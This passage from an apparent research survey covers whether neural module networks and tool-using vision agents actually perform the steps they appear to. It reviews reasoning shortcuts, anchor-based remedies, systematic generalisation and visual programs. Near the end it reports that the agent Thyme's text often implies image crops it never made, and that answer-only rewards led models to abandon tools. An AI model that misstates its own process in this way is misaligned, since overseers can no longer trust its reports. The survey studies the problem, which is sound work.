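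H = −Σᵢ log(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ), where j covers only the numbers within ten words of word i

Suppose that, of the links from the word "touchdown" to numbers, 30% go to numbers within ten words of it. The word then adds 1.20 to the loss, and raising the share to 90% reduces this to 0.11. How the links divide among the nearby numbers makes no difference. `find-date` and `relocate` have similar losses, so `relocate` is also encouraged to link a kick to a kicker's name close to it.

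With a small recurrent network (a GRU) reading the text, the proximity loss raised the answer score from 57.3 to 73.1. Both GRU networks were also trained with output labels for 1,000 questions, but these labels contributed much less. Removing them while keeping the proximity loss lowered the score only from 73.1 to 71.8. With BERT in place of the GRU, training failed altogether without the proximity loss.

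These scores measure the accuracy of the answers, not the faithfulness of the modules. The loss trains the links between words and numbers, and it is equally low whether `find` selects every touchdown or only the longest. The network with an error of 46.3 in the later study was already trained with this loss, so the loss is not enough to make the modules faithful.

### Adding tasks

Research on reasoning shortcuts, where wrong concepts lead to right answers, offers further remedies, including the training on several tasks described earlier. As with paired questions, the choice of tasks matters.

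In their 2026 introduction, Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a network learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The table compares the correct reading with two wrong ones and includes two possible extra tasks.

| How the network reads the two pairs | Sums | Is the first digit larger? | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 3, 2 (correct) | 9 and 5 | No, yes | 20 and 6 |
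| 3, 6 and 4, 1 | 9 and 5 | No, yes | 18 and 4 |
| 5, 4 and 2, 3 | 9 and 5 | Yes, no | 20 and 6 |

Asking which digit is larger rules out only the last reading, and asking for the product rules out only the middle one, so asking both questions leaves just the correct reading.

The right combination of tasks can work very well. In a test by Marconato and colleagues using a few digit pairs, networks trained on sums alone had an F1 score of 0 out of 100 for recognising the digits. Training on products alone gave 38 to 78, depending on the system, and training on both gave 98 to 100.

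*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports that background knowledge about the concepts similarly improves results only where it resolves an ambiguity that the answers leave open. Researchers can sometimes look for such ambiguities before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether a set of rules allows exactly one assignment of concepts, and traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Such a check requires knowing the rules in advance, so it would suit networks with fixed operations better than those that learn to count or relate objects.

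### Reconstruction and entropy

Another remedy is to make the network reconstruct its input from the concepts it predicts. If it labels both a 2 and a 5 as 4, the label doesn't determine which digit to draw. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, perfect reconstruction prevents different concepts from sharing a label. It doesn't prevent concepts from swapping labels, because a network that labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 can still redraw both. Reconstruction is also hard for photographs, where the network would have to separate a pedestrian from the background before redrawing the pedestrian.

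An entropy term instead rewards the network for using all the concept labels about equally often. This discourages it from reading every digit as a 4 but is not guaranteed to reduce the number of shortcuts. On the real driving scenes described earlier, adding the term raised the concept score from 39.4 to 48.1, still well below the score with concept labels.

It would fit `find` poorly, because most boxes in a picture do not show the object in question. With two dogs and 36 boxes, using "dog" and "not dog" equally often would mean selecting 18 boxes.

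*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compares these remedies on digit addition with many combinations missing from the training data. It uses three systems that connect recognition to rules in different ways. The table shows F1 scores for digit recognition, out of 100.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
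| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Entropy and labels | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All three | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| One labelled image per digit, used as an anchor | 96 | 98 | 95 |

No single remedy in the first four rows solved the problem, and even the best combinations failed with Semantic Loss. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) also concludes that how a system connects its rules to the neural network is critical. A remedy that works in one module network might therefore fail in another.

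### One labelled example per concept

The last row of the table uses far fewer labels than the rows that label every 4 and 9. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, z, and does the same for the labelled example of each digit. An image's probability of being digit c depends on its distance from that digit's example, or anchor, a_c:

P(c) = exp(−‖z − a_c‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖z − aₖ‖²)

If an image's squared distance is 1 from the anchor for 4, 3 from the anchor for 5, and much larger from the rest, the network gives 4 a probability of 88%. When a sum is wrong, training moves the image's position towards digits that would correct it, and more strongly towards those whose anchors are already close. Training an ordinary network does not favour the most similar-looking digit in this way.

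Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that, under certain assumptions, one labelled example per concept leaves no more shortcuts than labelling every occurrence of those concepts. The key assumption is that all images of a concept end up closest to the same anchor, even if it is the wrong one. One labelled example from each group is then enough to name it correctly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will form these groups.

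The method depends heavily on having an example for every concept. On a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's concept score was 94 with a complete set of examples, 65 with one concept missing and 42 with two missing.

The researchers labelled 126 images of real driving scenes for 21 concepts each, 2,646 yes-or-no labels in total. The concept score rose only from 8 to 16, with a standard deviation of about 15 across runs. The starting score is far below the 39.4 that Marconato and colleagues reported for the same type of system, so the set-ups evidently differ.

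*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) describes Soft-PNet, a newer method that also anchors each concept with one labelled image and altered copies of it. Soft-PNet starts from a stored list of concept combinations that fit the answer, whereas Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method needs a loss function that encodes the rules of each task.

For a sum of 10, the list contains nine pairs, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). Suppose the anchors give the first image a probability of 0.6 for 3 and 0.3 for 8, and give the second image 0.5 for 7 and 0.1 for 2. The pair (3, 7) scores 0.30 and (8, 2) scores 0.03. If the other pairs score close to 0, (3, 7) gets about 91% of the weight in training, which pushes the network towards that pair.

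| Concept accuracy | Similar search without anchors | Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | 27.3% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| Small Sudoku boards of handwritten digits | 31.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Coloured shapes | Not applicable | 91.5% | 90.3% |

On digit addition, the older method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs, compared with 6 for Soft-PNet. Galván-López and colleagues attribute the older method's variation to runs that collapsed into shortcuts, so one example per digit doesn't reliably prevent them.

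The researchers also removed parts of Soft-PNet on the Sudoku task. Without anchors to score the candidates, the F1 score for judging board validity fell from 88.5 to 32.0. They call this the most damaging change, but keeping only one candidate per board reduced the score further, to 2.7. When there are too many possible combinations to list, the quality of the stored list also limits the method. Galván-López and colleagues leave tests on real driving scenes for future work.

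Neither paper tests a module network, and `find` would be a harder case. There are only ten digits, but `find` has to recognise whatever the questions mention, so every new word would need its own example. One example may also be ambiguous. An anchor for "dog" that shows a black dog fits both "dog" and "black dog", the two meanings that `find` confuses when it does the job of `filter`. The theorem avoids this by assuming that white dogs are also closest to the anchor for "dog". In practice, adding a white dog as a second example would probably help.

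### Showing which concepts are ambiguous

A system that still has some shortcuts can at least indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) trains several concept networks to give correct answers while encouraging them to use different concepts, then averages their predictions. The networks should agree on a concept if the correct answers determine it, and the average should be uncertain if the answers don't.

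In the earlier example with 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, averaging the correct solution and the shortcut gives each digit two possible readings, each with 50% probability. This correctly marks all three digits as ambiguous.

A single network that predicts each digit independently can't express this kind of uncertainty without making mistakes. If it gave each image in 0 + 1 an even chance of being 0 or 1, the sum would be 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. A `find` module that scores boxes independently has the same limitation, because it can't represent "either these two boxes or those two".

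The simplest version for a module network would be to train it several times and compare the outputs of `find` on the same pictures. Where the runs disagreed, we would know without any labels that the output was ambiguous or poorly learned. But every run could learn the same shortcut, so agreement would be weaker evidence that `find` is faithful.

This approach can reduce the number of labels needed to correct the concepts, though it doesn't correct them itself. Marconato and colleagues use the uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label. They report in their 2026 introduction that this works better than using the uncertainty of a single standard model, which is often overconfident about wrong concepts.

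## Do faithful modules handle new combinations better?

Designers hope that a module that has learned one job will also do it in programs that never appeared in training. A network that can find dogs, filter for black things and compare counts should then be able to answer questions that combine these steps in new ways. Researchers call this ability systematic generalisation.

The earlier collapse, in which `find` returns only black dogs and `filter` does nothing, suggests why faithfulness should help. The two errors cancel in `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, but not in a new program that runs `find[dogs]` alone. Other errors cancel in every program, so the earlier network with an inverted `find` and a subtracting `count` can also count cats and llamas, as long as `find` recognises them. Unfaithful modules can generalise, depending on what is new about the test questions.

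### No benefit on photographs

Subramanian and colleagues divided NLVR2 in three ways, so that the test programs differed from the training programs:

- Training programs had a length of at most 7, and test programs were longer.
- Training programs used `filter` at most once, and test programs used it at least twice.
- No training program contained both `filter` and `with-relation`, and every test program contained both.

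The comparison covered a network with the flexible `count` module, one that counts by addition, and the most faithful network, which combines Graph-count, pretraining and hidden words. Their faithfulness scores on the ordinary data were 0.11, 0.28 and 0.47, respectively. The more faithful networks did not generalise better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

Subramanian and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these tests, which makes "best" hard to interpret. The flexible network was already the most accurate on the ordinary data, at 71.2% against 68.4% and 68.7% for the other two. If all three networks had lost five points on the new programs, it would still have scored highest without generalising any better than the others.

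### Large gains on text

On DROP, the same researchers found the opposite. They trained a network on questions that need a maximum or a "greater than" comparison, then tested it on questions that need a minimum or a "less than" comparison, using gold programs throughout. Its answer F1 was 32.3 without labels for module outputs and 78.3 with them.

The paragraph with field goals of 31, 38 and 39 yards shows how such a large gap could arise. If every training question asks for the longest goal, `find` can select that goal by itself. Suppose it puts 0.98 of its attention on the 39-yard goal and 0.01 on each of the others. For a question about the shortest goal, `find-min-num` imagines three draws from this list, and the chance that all three are 39 is

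0.98³ ≈ 94%

The network therefore answers 39. If `find` had selected all three goals equally, the correct answer, 31, would have received 70%. The result fits this account, but Subramanian and colleagues report only answer scores for the experiment. Because the same kind of labels had improved faithfulness on the full dataset, they infer that the better network was more faithful.

Gupta and colleagues tested their paired training, which encourages `find` to return the same output for related questions, on two groups of programs held out of the training data. The first group, complex arithmetic, includes questions such as how much higher the highest amount of arsenic in a passage is than the lowest. The training data contained only simpler sums and differences, without a step that picks the highest or lowest number. Programs in the second group filter a list before picking its largest or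 smallest item, as in "Who scored the shortest touchdown in the first half?"

Suppose a game's shortest touchdown came in the second half. A `find` module that also does what `find-min-num` should do returns only that touchdown. This works for "Who scored the shortest touchdown?", but a `filter` for the first half, placed between the two modules, would have no touchdowns to keep.

| Answer F1 on unseen programs | MTMSN (no modules) | Module network | With paired training |
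|---|---|---|---|
| Complex arithmetic | 44.1 | 29.5 | 47.2 |
| Complex arithmetic, gold programs | Not applicable | 42.1 | 54.7 |
| Filter, then largest or smallest | 59.3 | 55.6 | 62.3 |
| Filter, then largest or smallest, gold programs | Not applicable | 59.7 | 71.5 |

Paired training added 17.7 points on unseen programs in the first experiment and 6.7 in the second, but only 2.9 and 0.5 on validation questions with familiar programs, so it did more than improve the network in general. Gold programs raised every score, so the parser also struggled with new combinations.

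Gupta and colleagues warn that the test sets are quite small. When the network generated its own programs, its lead over MTMSN could have been due to chance (p = 0.5). With gold programs the lead was significant (p = 0.05), although MTMSN had no comparable help. Gupta and colleagues measured faithfulness only on the ordinary questions, not on those that required unseen programs.

### Faithful for some colours only

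New combinations can appear in pictures as well as in programs. CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of CLEVR, restricts the colours of two shapes. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two palettes. Spheres can have any colour in both conditions.

*Transparency by Design* reports how its mask-passing network performed after training on condition A only. It answered 98.8% of questions correctly on A and 75.4% on B. The researchers also measured how often it identified individual objects correctly:

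| | Shape, A colours | Shape, B colours | Colour, A objects | Colour, B objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 90% | 22% | 91% | 84% |
| After further training on B | 77% | 81% | 90% | 86% |

In one picture, the module for cubes missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder. The module for brown things found the brown cylinder, although brown cylinders never appeared in training.

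Like NS-VQA in the earlier test with swapped colours, the network had probably learned to tell cubes from cylinders by their colours. It could not identify colours by shape in the same way, because every shape comes in at least four colours. The same design had produced almost perfect masks on standard CLEVR. A high faithfulness score therefore applies only to the kind of pictures in the test, and the cube module would have looked faithful if it had been checked only on familiar colours.

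Readable masks did not help much with the new colours. The generic-module network, whose feature maps people can't read, scored 73.7% on B, only 1.7 points below the mask-passing network. But the masks may have helped the network adapt. After further training on 3,000 pictures and 30,000 questions from condition B, the mask-passing network scored 96.9% on A and 96.3% on B. When the generic-module network's developers had earlier trained it further in the same way, it reached 92.7% on B but fell to 76.1% on A.

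### The shape of the program

The way modules are connected can matter more than what is inside them. In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) built a test called SQOOP, in which a network answers questions such as "Is A left of B?" about pictures of five scattered letters and digits. The 36 possible objects and four relations give 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each object named first in a training question is paired with only one other object. The network learns from 144 questions, shown with about a million pictures, and must answer the other 4,896.

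The experiment compared two ways of connecting the same three modules. In the tree, one module receives the first object word, another receives the second, and a third combines their outputs according to the relation. In the chain, the module for the second object receives the output of the module for the first. The tree was almost perfect on the hardest version of the task, while the chain did barely better than guessing. MAC, which has no named modules, got 13.7% of the answers wrong.

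In the tree, neither object module receives the other's word or output, so neither can adapt to that word. In the chain, the second module can learn something that works only for the pairs in the training data.

Networks that had to learn their own structure often failed to learn the tree, which worked better than the chain. When a network began with a 10% probability of choosing the tree, it kept using the chain on the hardest version of the task and got 32% or 48% of the answers wrong, depending on the module design. In another experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues fixed the tree but let each module learn which words to attend to. The error rate was 27.2% when each object had one partner and 2.8% when it had two.

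They also measured how clearly the modules divided the words between them. For each of the two object words, they took the most attention that any module gave it, ignoring attention to the relation word. The score is the lower of these two values. It is 1 if each object word has its own module and 0 if both modules attend only to the same one. On the hardest version, networks with high scores generalised much better. With two partners per object, many networks generalised well with scores of only about 0.6. The score measures what modules receive, not what they output, so it covers only part of faithfulness.

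### New connections between modules

SQOOP changes only the words in its questions and always uses the same tree. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) changes which steps occur together. CLEVR has questions about "cubes or cylinders left of the red object" and about things that are "the same size as the red object", but none that combine "or" with a "same size" phrase. CLOSURE has seven types of question with new combinations of this kind, all about ordinary CLEVR pictures.

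They tested the generic-module network and a new one, Vector-NMN. The generic modules pass on full feature maps, whereas a Vector-NMN module keeps only the largest value of each feature, so it outputs a single short list. The table gives accuracy with gold programs on four of the seven types, and accuracy on the most similar CLEVR questions.

| New combination | Generic, similar questions | Generic, new questions | Vector-NMN, similar questions | Vector-NMN, new questions |
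|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" with a matching property | 94.4% | 44.8% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| "Or" with a matching property and a position | 93.1% | 47.9% | 89.9% | 88.6% |
| "And" with a matching property and a position | 99.0% | 64.9% | 98.1% | 86.3% |
| Position relative to an object found by matching | 98.3% | 79.3% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

To find out why Vector-NMN generalised better, Bahdanau and colleagues gave the generic modules direct access to the picture, as in that model. They also built a version that shared weights between modules but still passed on full feature maps. Neither generalised as well as Vector-NMN, so they concluded that the smaller output of its modules is a key cause.

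It is unclear why generic modules did so well on SQOOP and so badly on CLOSURE. One possible explanation is that two modules that always appear together can develop their own way of encoding information. In SQOOP, the object modules always pass their outputs to the relation module, so any encoding that the relation module can use will work. In CLOSURE, a module may receive output from a module it never followed in training, and it may not be able to use that module's encoding. Modules that pass only a short list of numbers have less room to develop such pair-specific encodings.

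Vector-NMN shows that modules can generalise without being readable. Its modules output short lists of numbers that don't indicate which objects a module has selected. Bahdanau and colleagues measured only accuracy.

NS-VQA had the opposite problem in their tests. Its fixed Python functions do what their names say, but its program writer produced wrong programs, so it answered only 33.3% of the new "and" questions correctly. After the researchers trained the program writer on 36 extra examples of each question type, paired with programs, accuracy rose to 100% on all seven types. The functions could therefore handle the new combinations when given the right programs.

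### How finely should designers divide the modules?

A designer could use one module to recognise every property, one for colours and another for shapes, or a separate module for each colour and each shape. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) compared these options at three stages of the network: the image encoder, which turns the picture into features; the modules that follow the program; and the classifier that produces the answer.

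The study's main test used handwritten digits in five colours, three sizes and three levels of brightness, for a total of 450 combinations. The networks trained on some combinations and answered questions about others. All of them scored close to 100% accuracy on familiar combinations. On new ones, the best designs had a separate image encoder for each group of properties, such as one for colours and one for digits. They beat designs with a single shared encoder and designs with a separate encoder for every property value, in some cases by about 15 percentage points. In two of the tasks, training on ten times as many examples did not improve accuracy on new combinations.

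D'Amario and colleagues then gave Vector-NMN grouped encoders and trained it on CLEVR-CoGenT:

| | Shared encoder | Grouped encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar colours, all questions | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| Swapped colours, all questions | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| Swapped colours, "What shape is it?" | 40% | 52% |
| Swapped colours, "What colour is it?" | 60% | 67% |
| Swapped colours, "Are they the same shape?" | 89% | 79% |

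The drop in the last row may reflect better shape recognition. In condition B, a network that judges shape by colour mistakes every cube for a cylinder and every cylinder for a cube. It can still tell whether two objects have the same shape, because the swap affects both. This would explain how the network with the shared encoder could score 89% on comparisons while naming only 40% of shapes correctly. If grouped encoders correct only some of the shapes, the errors no longer cancel and comparisons become less accurate. D'Amario and colleagues measured only answers, so this explanation is untested.

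The finer division that helped with new pictures made Vector-NMN worse on all seven types of CLOSURE question, which test new programs. On the "or" questions in the first row of the earlier table, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 70.3%. D'Amario and colleagues suggest that a larger set of modules allows a greater variety of networks, so a network assembled for a new type of program may differ more from those in training.

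### Restricting what each phrase can depend on

The tree-building model from *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* works out the set of objects for each phrase from the words in that phrase alone. Without any program labels, it reached 96.1% accuracy on CLOSURE, compared with 72.4% for MAC, 71.3% for Vector-NMN with its own programs and 94.4% for Vector-NMN with gold programs. Scoring was slightly more lenient for the tree model and MAC on one ambiguous type of question.

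The researchers then relaxed the model's restrictions one at a time. CLEVR-Humans, the last column, contains questions that people wrote about CLEVR pictures.

| Version | CLEVR | CLOSURE | CLEVR-Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 99.1% | 96.1% | 75.8% |
| No fixed operations for "and" and "or" | 98.9% | 91.8% | 76.3% |
| One flexible module for everything | 99.0% | 83.8% | 72.0% |
| Words carry information about the whole question | 98.9% | 87.5% | 76.1% |

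The four versions perform almost identically on CLEVR. On CLOSURE, both a more flexible module and more informative words lower the average, though results for the second and fourth versions varied by 10 to 12 points between runs. Flexible modules and informative words are the two sources of unfaithful behaviour that Subramanian and colleagues identified on NLVR2.

The full model's sets of objects were mostly correct on CLEVR, so a model can be highly faithful and also generalise well. The comparison between versions measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the weaker versions' sets were less faithful. In one of the 25 CLOSURE errors the researchers examined, the flexible module had merged two reasoning steps and selected the wrong objects.

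### Why do the results conflict?

The kind of test probably explains much of the difference. The DROP test reverses the operation, so a `find` module that selects the longest goal gives wrong answers. The NLVR2 tests don't necessarily expose a collapse. For example, in the new program `count(filter[small](filter[black](find[dogs])))`, `find` can return the small black dogs if the vector for "dogs" carries information about "small" and "black". The count is then correct even if both filters do nothing. A longer program or an added `with-relation` doesn't necessarily prevent this either. A better test would be to train the model on sentences about black dogs and then ask it for the number of all dogs.

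The pretrained encoder may also have made the NLVR2 tests easier for the flexible network. LXMERT was trained on pictures and sentences before it was trained with any programs, so a sentence that needs a new pair of modules may contain nothing new to LXMERT. The flexible `count` module can use LXMERT's features directly. Running LXMERT without modules on the three divisions would show how accurate it is alone, but Subramanian and colleagues report its accuracy only on the ordinary data. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the DROP network also used a pretrained encoder, BERT, and still scored only 32.3 without output labels.

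A third explanation may be that faithfulness on NLVR2 was low. Even the best network scored 0.47 out of an attainable 0.89, and its `count` module must work with whatever boxes it receives. If each step independently had an 80% chance of producing a usable output, every step would succeed in 64% of two-step programs and 33% of five-step programs. At 99% per step, which might be realistic for CLEVR's simple shapes, every step would succeed in 95% of five-step programs. The flexible `count` module can avoid some of these errors by using the visual features. If this explanation is right, the most faithful network should have lost the most accuracy on the longer programs, but the accuracy figures needed to check this are missing.

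The researchers also changed different things in the two experiments. On DROP, they kept the modules and added a training signal. On NLVR2, they compared networks with different `count` modules, and the most faithful network also had pretraining and hidden words. The gains on DROP might therefore come partly from the added signal rather than from faithfulness.

Training a single design repeatedly avoids this problem, since the runs differ only by chance. The SQOOP study did this with MAC. On the hardest version, 3 of 15 runs generalised with an error rate of about 0.5%. In those runs, each of the two object words had a processing step that focused strongly on it. No one has published comparable runs of a module network along with scores for its modules' outputs.

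## Are ready-made modules called by a written program more faithful?

Instead of training modules together, a system can use existing vision models as modules and have a language model write a program that calls them for each question. Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) presented an early system of this kind, VisProg, in *Visual Programming*. VisProg shows the language model GPT-3 a few instructions with matching programs, and GPT-3 then writes a program for a new instruction. The system needs no training for the task and displays the output of each step as a "visual rationale". *ViperGPT* followed with programs in ordinary Python, partly because learning programs and modules at the same time had proved difficult.

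For "All the dogs are black", such a program might be:

```
dogs  = find(picture, "dog")
black = [d for d in dogs if ask(d, "Is this dog black?") == "yes"]
answer = (len(dogs) == len(black))
```

The `find` function calls an object detector, `ask` calls a model that answers questions about pictures, and Python does the counting.

### What fixed modules rule out

In a jointly trained network, `find` can learn to leave out the white dog because doing so makes some answers right. In this design, a wrong answer doesn't change the detector's weights, so the detector can't learn to do another module's job. It also receives only the picture and the word "dog", so its boxes, like NS-VQA's list of objects, don't depend on the rest of the question.

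The language model can still merge two steps by writing `find(picture, "black dog")`, but anyone who reads the program can see that it has done so. When a trained network merges `find` and `filter`, the change is hidden in the weights.

Fixed modules also can't learn to compensate for one another's weaknesses, so duplicate boxes from a detector, for example, still inflate the count. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) therefore trains VisProg's detector and question-answering model on the new tasks. Training starts with programs that call one of these models once and works up to four calls. No second model can mask an error when there is only one call, but with several calls, training on the final answer would again let the models divide the work in unintended ways.

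### What can still go wrong

The program itself may be wrong. In a preliminary evaluation in *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), faulty program logic caused 58% of all errors.

A module may also return the wrong output, such as a box around a bush instead of a dog. No known study has scored ready-made modules on the annotated NLVR2 boxes, so we can't compare them directly with the best jointly trained network, which scored 0.47.

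Finally, the program may consist of one line, `ask(picture, "Are all the dogs black?")`. As with `extract-answer`, the trace then contains no separate reasoning steps.

This shortcut is tempting because a program doesn't always beat the vision model it calls. Wu and colleagues compared the two, using a small language model to write the programs:

| | GQA | TallyQA (counting) | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
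| Vision model alone | 44.7% | 29.9% | 55.4% |
| Programs | 43.1% | 45.4% | 59.7% |
| Programs after repair | 46.3% | 46.4% | 61.4% |

Programs help most with counting, probably because Python counts more reliably than the vision model. On GQA, programs did slightly worse than the vision model until Wu and colleagues repaired them. When a larger model wrote the programs, they reached 65.0% on NLVR2 after repair. The most faithful jointly trained network reached 68.7%, but it had been trained on NLVR2, and the two systems may have been tested on different examples.

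### Finding the faulty step

VDebugger, the repair system in this comparison, consists of a critic and a refiner. The critic reads the program along with the value of each variable after each line, and the refiner rewrites the part that the critic marks as wrong. In one example, the question is whether some skiers wear jackets of the same colour. The program returns "yes" even though the list of colours contains two different values, so the critic marks the last line.

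The critic receives all this as text, without the picture, so it can flag that two colours don't fit the answer "yes", but not that the detector missed a third skier.

To train both parts, Wu and colleagues had a language model write programs for questions with known answers. They counted a program as correct if it returned the known answer. They then altered the correct programs at random points and kept the altered versions that returned a wrong answer. This produced 47,678 pairs of correct and incorrect programs without human labelling.

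A right answer is weak evidence that a program is correct, especially for true-or-false questions. On NLVR2, 25,085 of the original programs returned the right answer and 19,415 did not. If all the failures came from faulty programs that were in effect guessing, about as many faulty programs would have guessed right, and these would make up more than three quarters of the programs that returned the right answer. The true share is probably lower, since some programs crashed and others were sound but received wrong outputs from a vision model.

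Those sound programs cause a second problem, because the critic learns to treat every failed program as incorrect. If the 58% figure also held for the training data, about two in five failed programs would have had correct logic.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*, check each block of a program in three ways:

- The block must run.
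- Its logic must pass automatic tests, such as test cases for "and", "or" and "not".
- The output of any vision model it calls must agree with a cross-check by other models.

The third check comes closest to module-wise faithfulness, although it uses other models instead of an annotator. One example given of an error is a model that recognises a Labrador as a "dog". That output would be correct for `find(picture, "dog")`, so the check has to take the program's query into account.

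Gao and colleagues report that the automatic labels were 83% similar to manual ones. They used the labels to train a model that scores reasoning steps written in words. On 5,509 test steps, its best version was 92.3% accurate on whether the code had run, but only 61.0% on logic and 58.9% on module outputs. GPT-4o scored 82.2%, 54.7% and 56.8%.

### Using a program only where it should work

*VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026) has a language model write one program for a whole family of tasks, such as jigsaw puzzles or mazes. The model tests the program on labelled examples and revises it. The program outputs an answer and measurements of its own work, such as the strength of a repeating pattern it found.

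The system then searches for a rule based on these measurements that accepts as many training examples as possible while keeping the accepted answers accurate. The stricter standard requires at least 95% accuracy. A looser one requires at least 50% and evidence that the program beats an ordinary AI agent with tools. If a new picture satisfies the rule, the system returns the program's answer. Otherwise, the ordinary agent answers.

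Liu and colleagues also tested other ways to use the same programs, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent on two sets of visual puzzles:

| How the agent uses the program | TIR-Bench | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 62.9% | 37.2% |
| Reads it as written instructions | 69.4% | 44.4% |
| May call it | 73.2% | 44.9% |
| Sees its answer, then gives its own | 75.5% | 45.5% |
| Not involved if the program's answer passes the rule | 76.3% | 47.1% |

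In the fourth row, the agent's final step turned 10 correct program answers into wrong ones and corrected 4, out of 268 TIR-Bench questions. Returning the program's answer directly prevents such errors and guarantees that the answer came from the program.

In a related experiment, developing the programs without the rule for accepting answers lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 68.3% on TIR-Bench and from 46.6% to 42.0% on MIRA.

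But the rule can fail when it has few examples to learn from. MIRA supplied only about nine training examples per puzzle family. On one family, the program took over all 17 test questions and got 4 right, while the agent alone got 9 right.

The rule also checks only answers, so it can accept a program that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. The programs may call a model through a function like `ask`, so a single line can still hide most of the reasoning.

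### When answers train the use of tools

*Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes programs whose result is the answer from programs that only prepare the picture for a model, which then answers. A program of the second kind might crop and enlarge part of a photograph, but the model still has the whole photograph and can answer without using the crop. Training that rewards only the final answer does little to discourage this.

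*CodeV* measures how often this happens on V*, a test about small objects in large photographs. GPT-4o judges whether at least one of an agent's crops shows an object from the question. The last column is the third divided by the second.

| Agent | Correct answers | Correct answers with a relevant crop | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 59% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 43% |
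| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% | 8% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 80% |

DeepEyes and CodeV are equally accurate, but many more of CodeV's correct answers come with a relevant crop. Thyme rarely crops the image, though its text often implies that it did.

CodeV first learns from worked examples of code that processes images. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and, to a lesser extent, useful crops. A second model judges the crops without seeing the agent's reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on V* from 76.4% to 84.8%. The paper gives no faithfulness score for CodeV before reinforcement learning, so we don't know how much of the 80% faithfulness score is due to it.

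When the researchers trained the same starting model with a simpler reward, given only for correct answers, its accuracy still rose to 82.7%, but it drifted towards reasoning in text without using its tools.

The gains are smaller on harder pictures. On the very high-resolution images in HRBench-8K, CodeV answered 71.3% of questions correctly but had a relevant crop for only 13.3%, which is less than one in five of its correct answers.

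A relevant crop may also have little influence on the answer. To test this, the researchers masked the crops, replaced them with noise or another part of the picture, or removed them. CodeV's reasoning text changed in 79% to 90% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 8% to 10%. The answer changed even less often for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, in 1% to 6% of cases.

### Different definitions, different results

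*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* tests two of the same agents on V* using different measures. It also trains its own model with a reward for crops that are small but sufficient to answer the question. The last column gives the result for the model each paper trained.

| Measure on V* | Pixel-Reasoner | DeepEyes | Paper's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with a relevant crop (*CodeV*) | 43% | 59% | 80% |
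| Crops support the agent's answer | 26% | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-4o can answer correctly from the crops alone | 41% | 59% | 76% |
| Accuracy lost when wrong regions replace the crops | 1.6 points | 1.1 points | 3.7 points |

DeepEyes beats Pixel-Reasoner on the first three measures but not on the last. Its crops are more often relevant, yet replacing them hardly affects its accuracy. Neither agent's drop in accuracy was statistically significant, so the last row doesn't show which relies more on its crops. The paper's own model lost 3.7 points, which was significant but small.

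Without the reward for small crops, the model learned to select very large regions, sometimes the entire picture. Such a crop is sufficient for answering the question, but it doesn't show where the model found the answer.

*Journey Before Destination* instead measures the share of a model's statements about the picture that are wrong. In its repair method, a second model flags wrong statements and the first model rewrites them. On one test, this reduced wrong statements from 8.4% to 1.7% and raised answer accuracy from 35.0% to 39.7%. With a different model flagging the errors, wrong statements fell to 2.1% but answer accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so fewer wrong statements don't guarantee more correct answers.

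All three studies use a model as a judge. In *Journey Before Destination*, the ratings of the best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of faithfulness. The most successful repairs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find errors. If both models miss the same kinds of errors, those errors will remain after the repair and won't affect the score.

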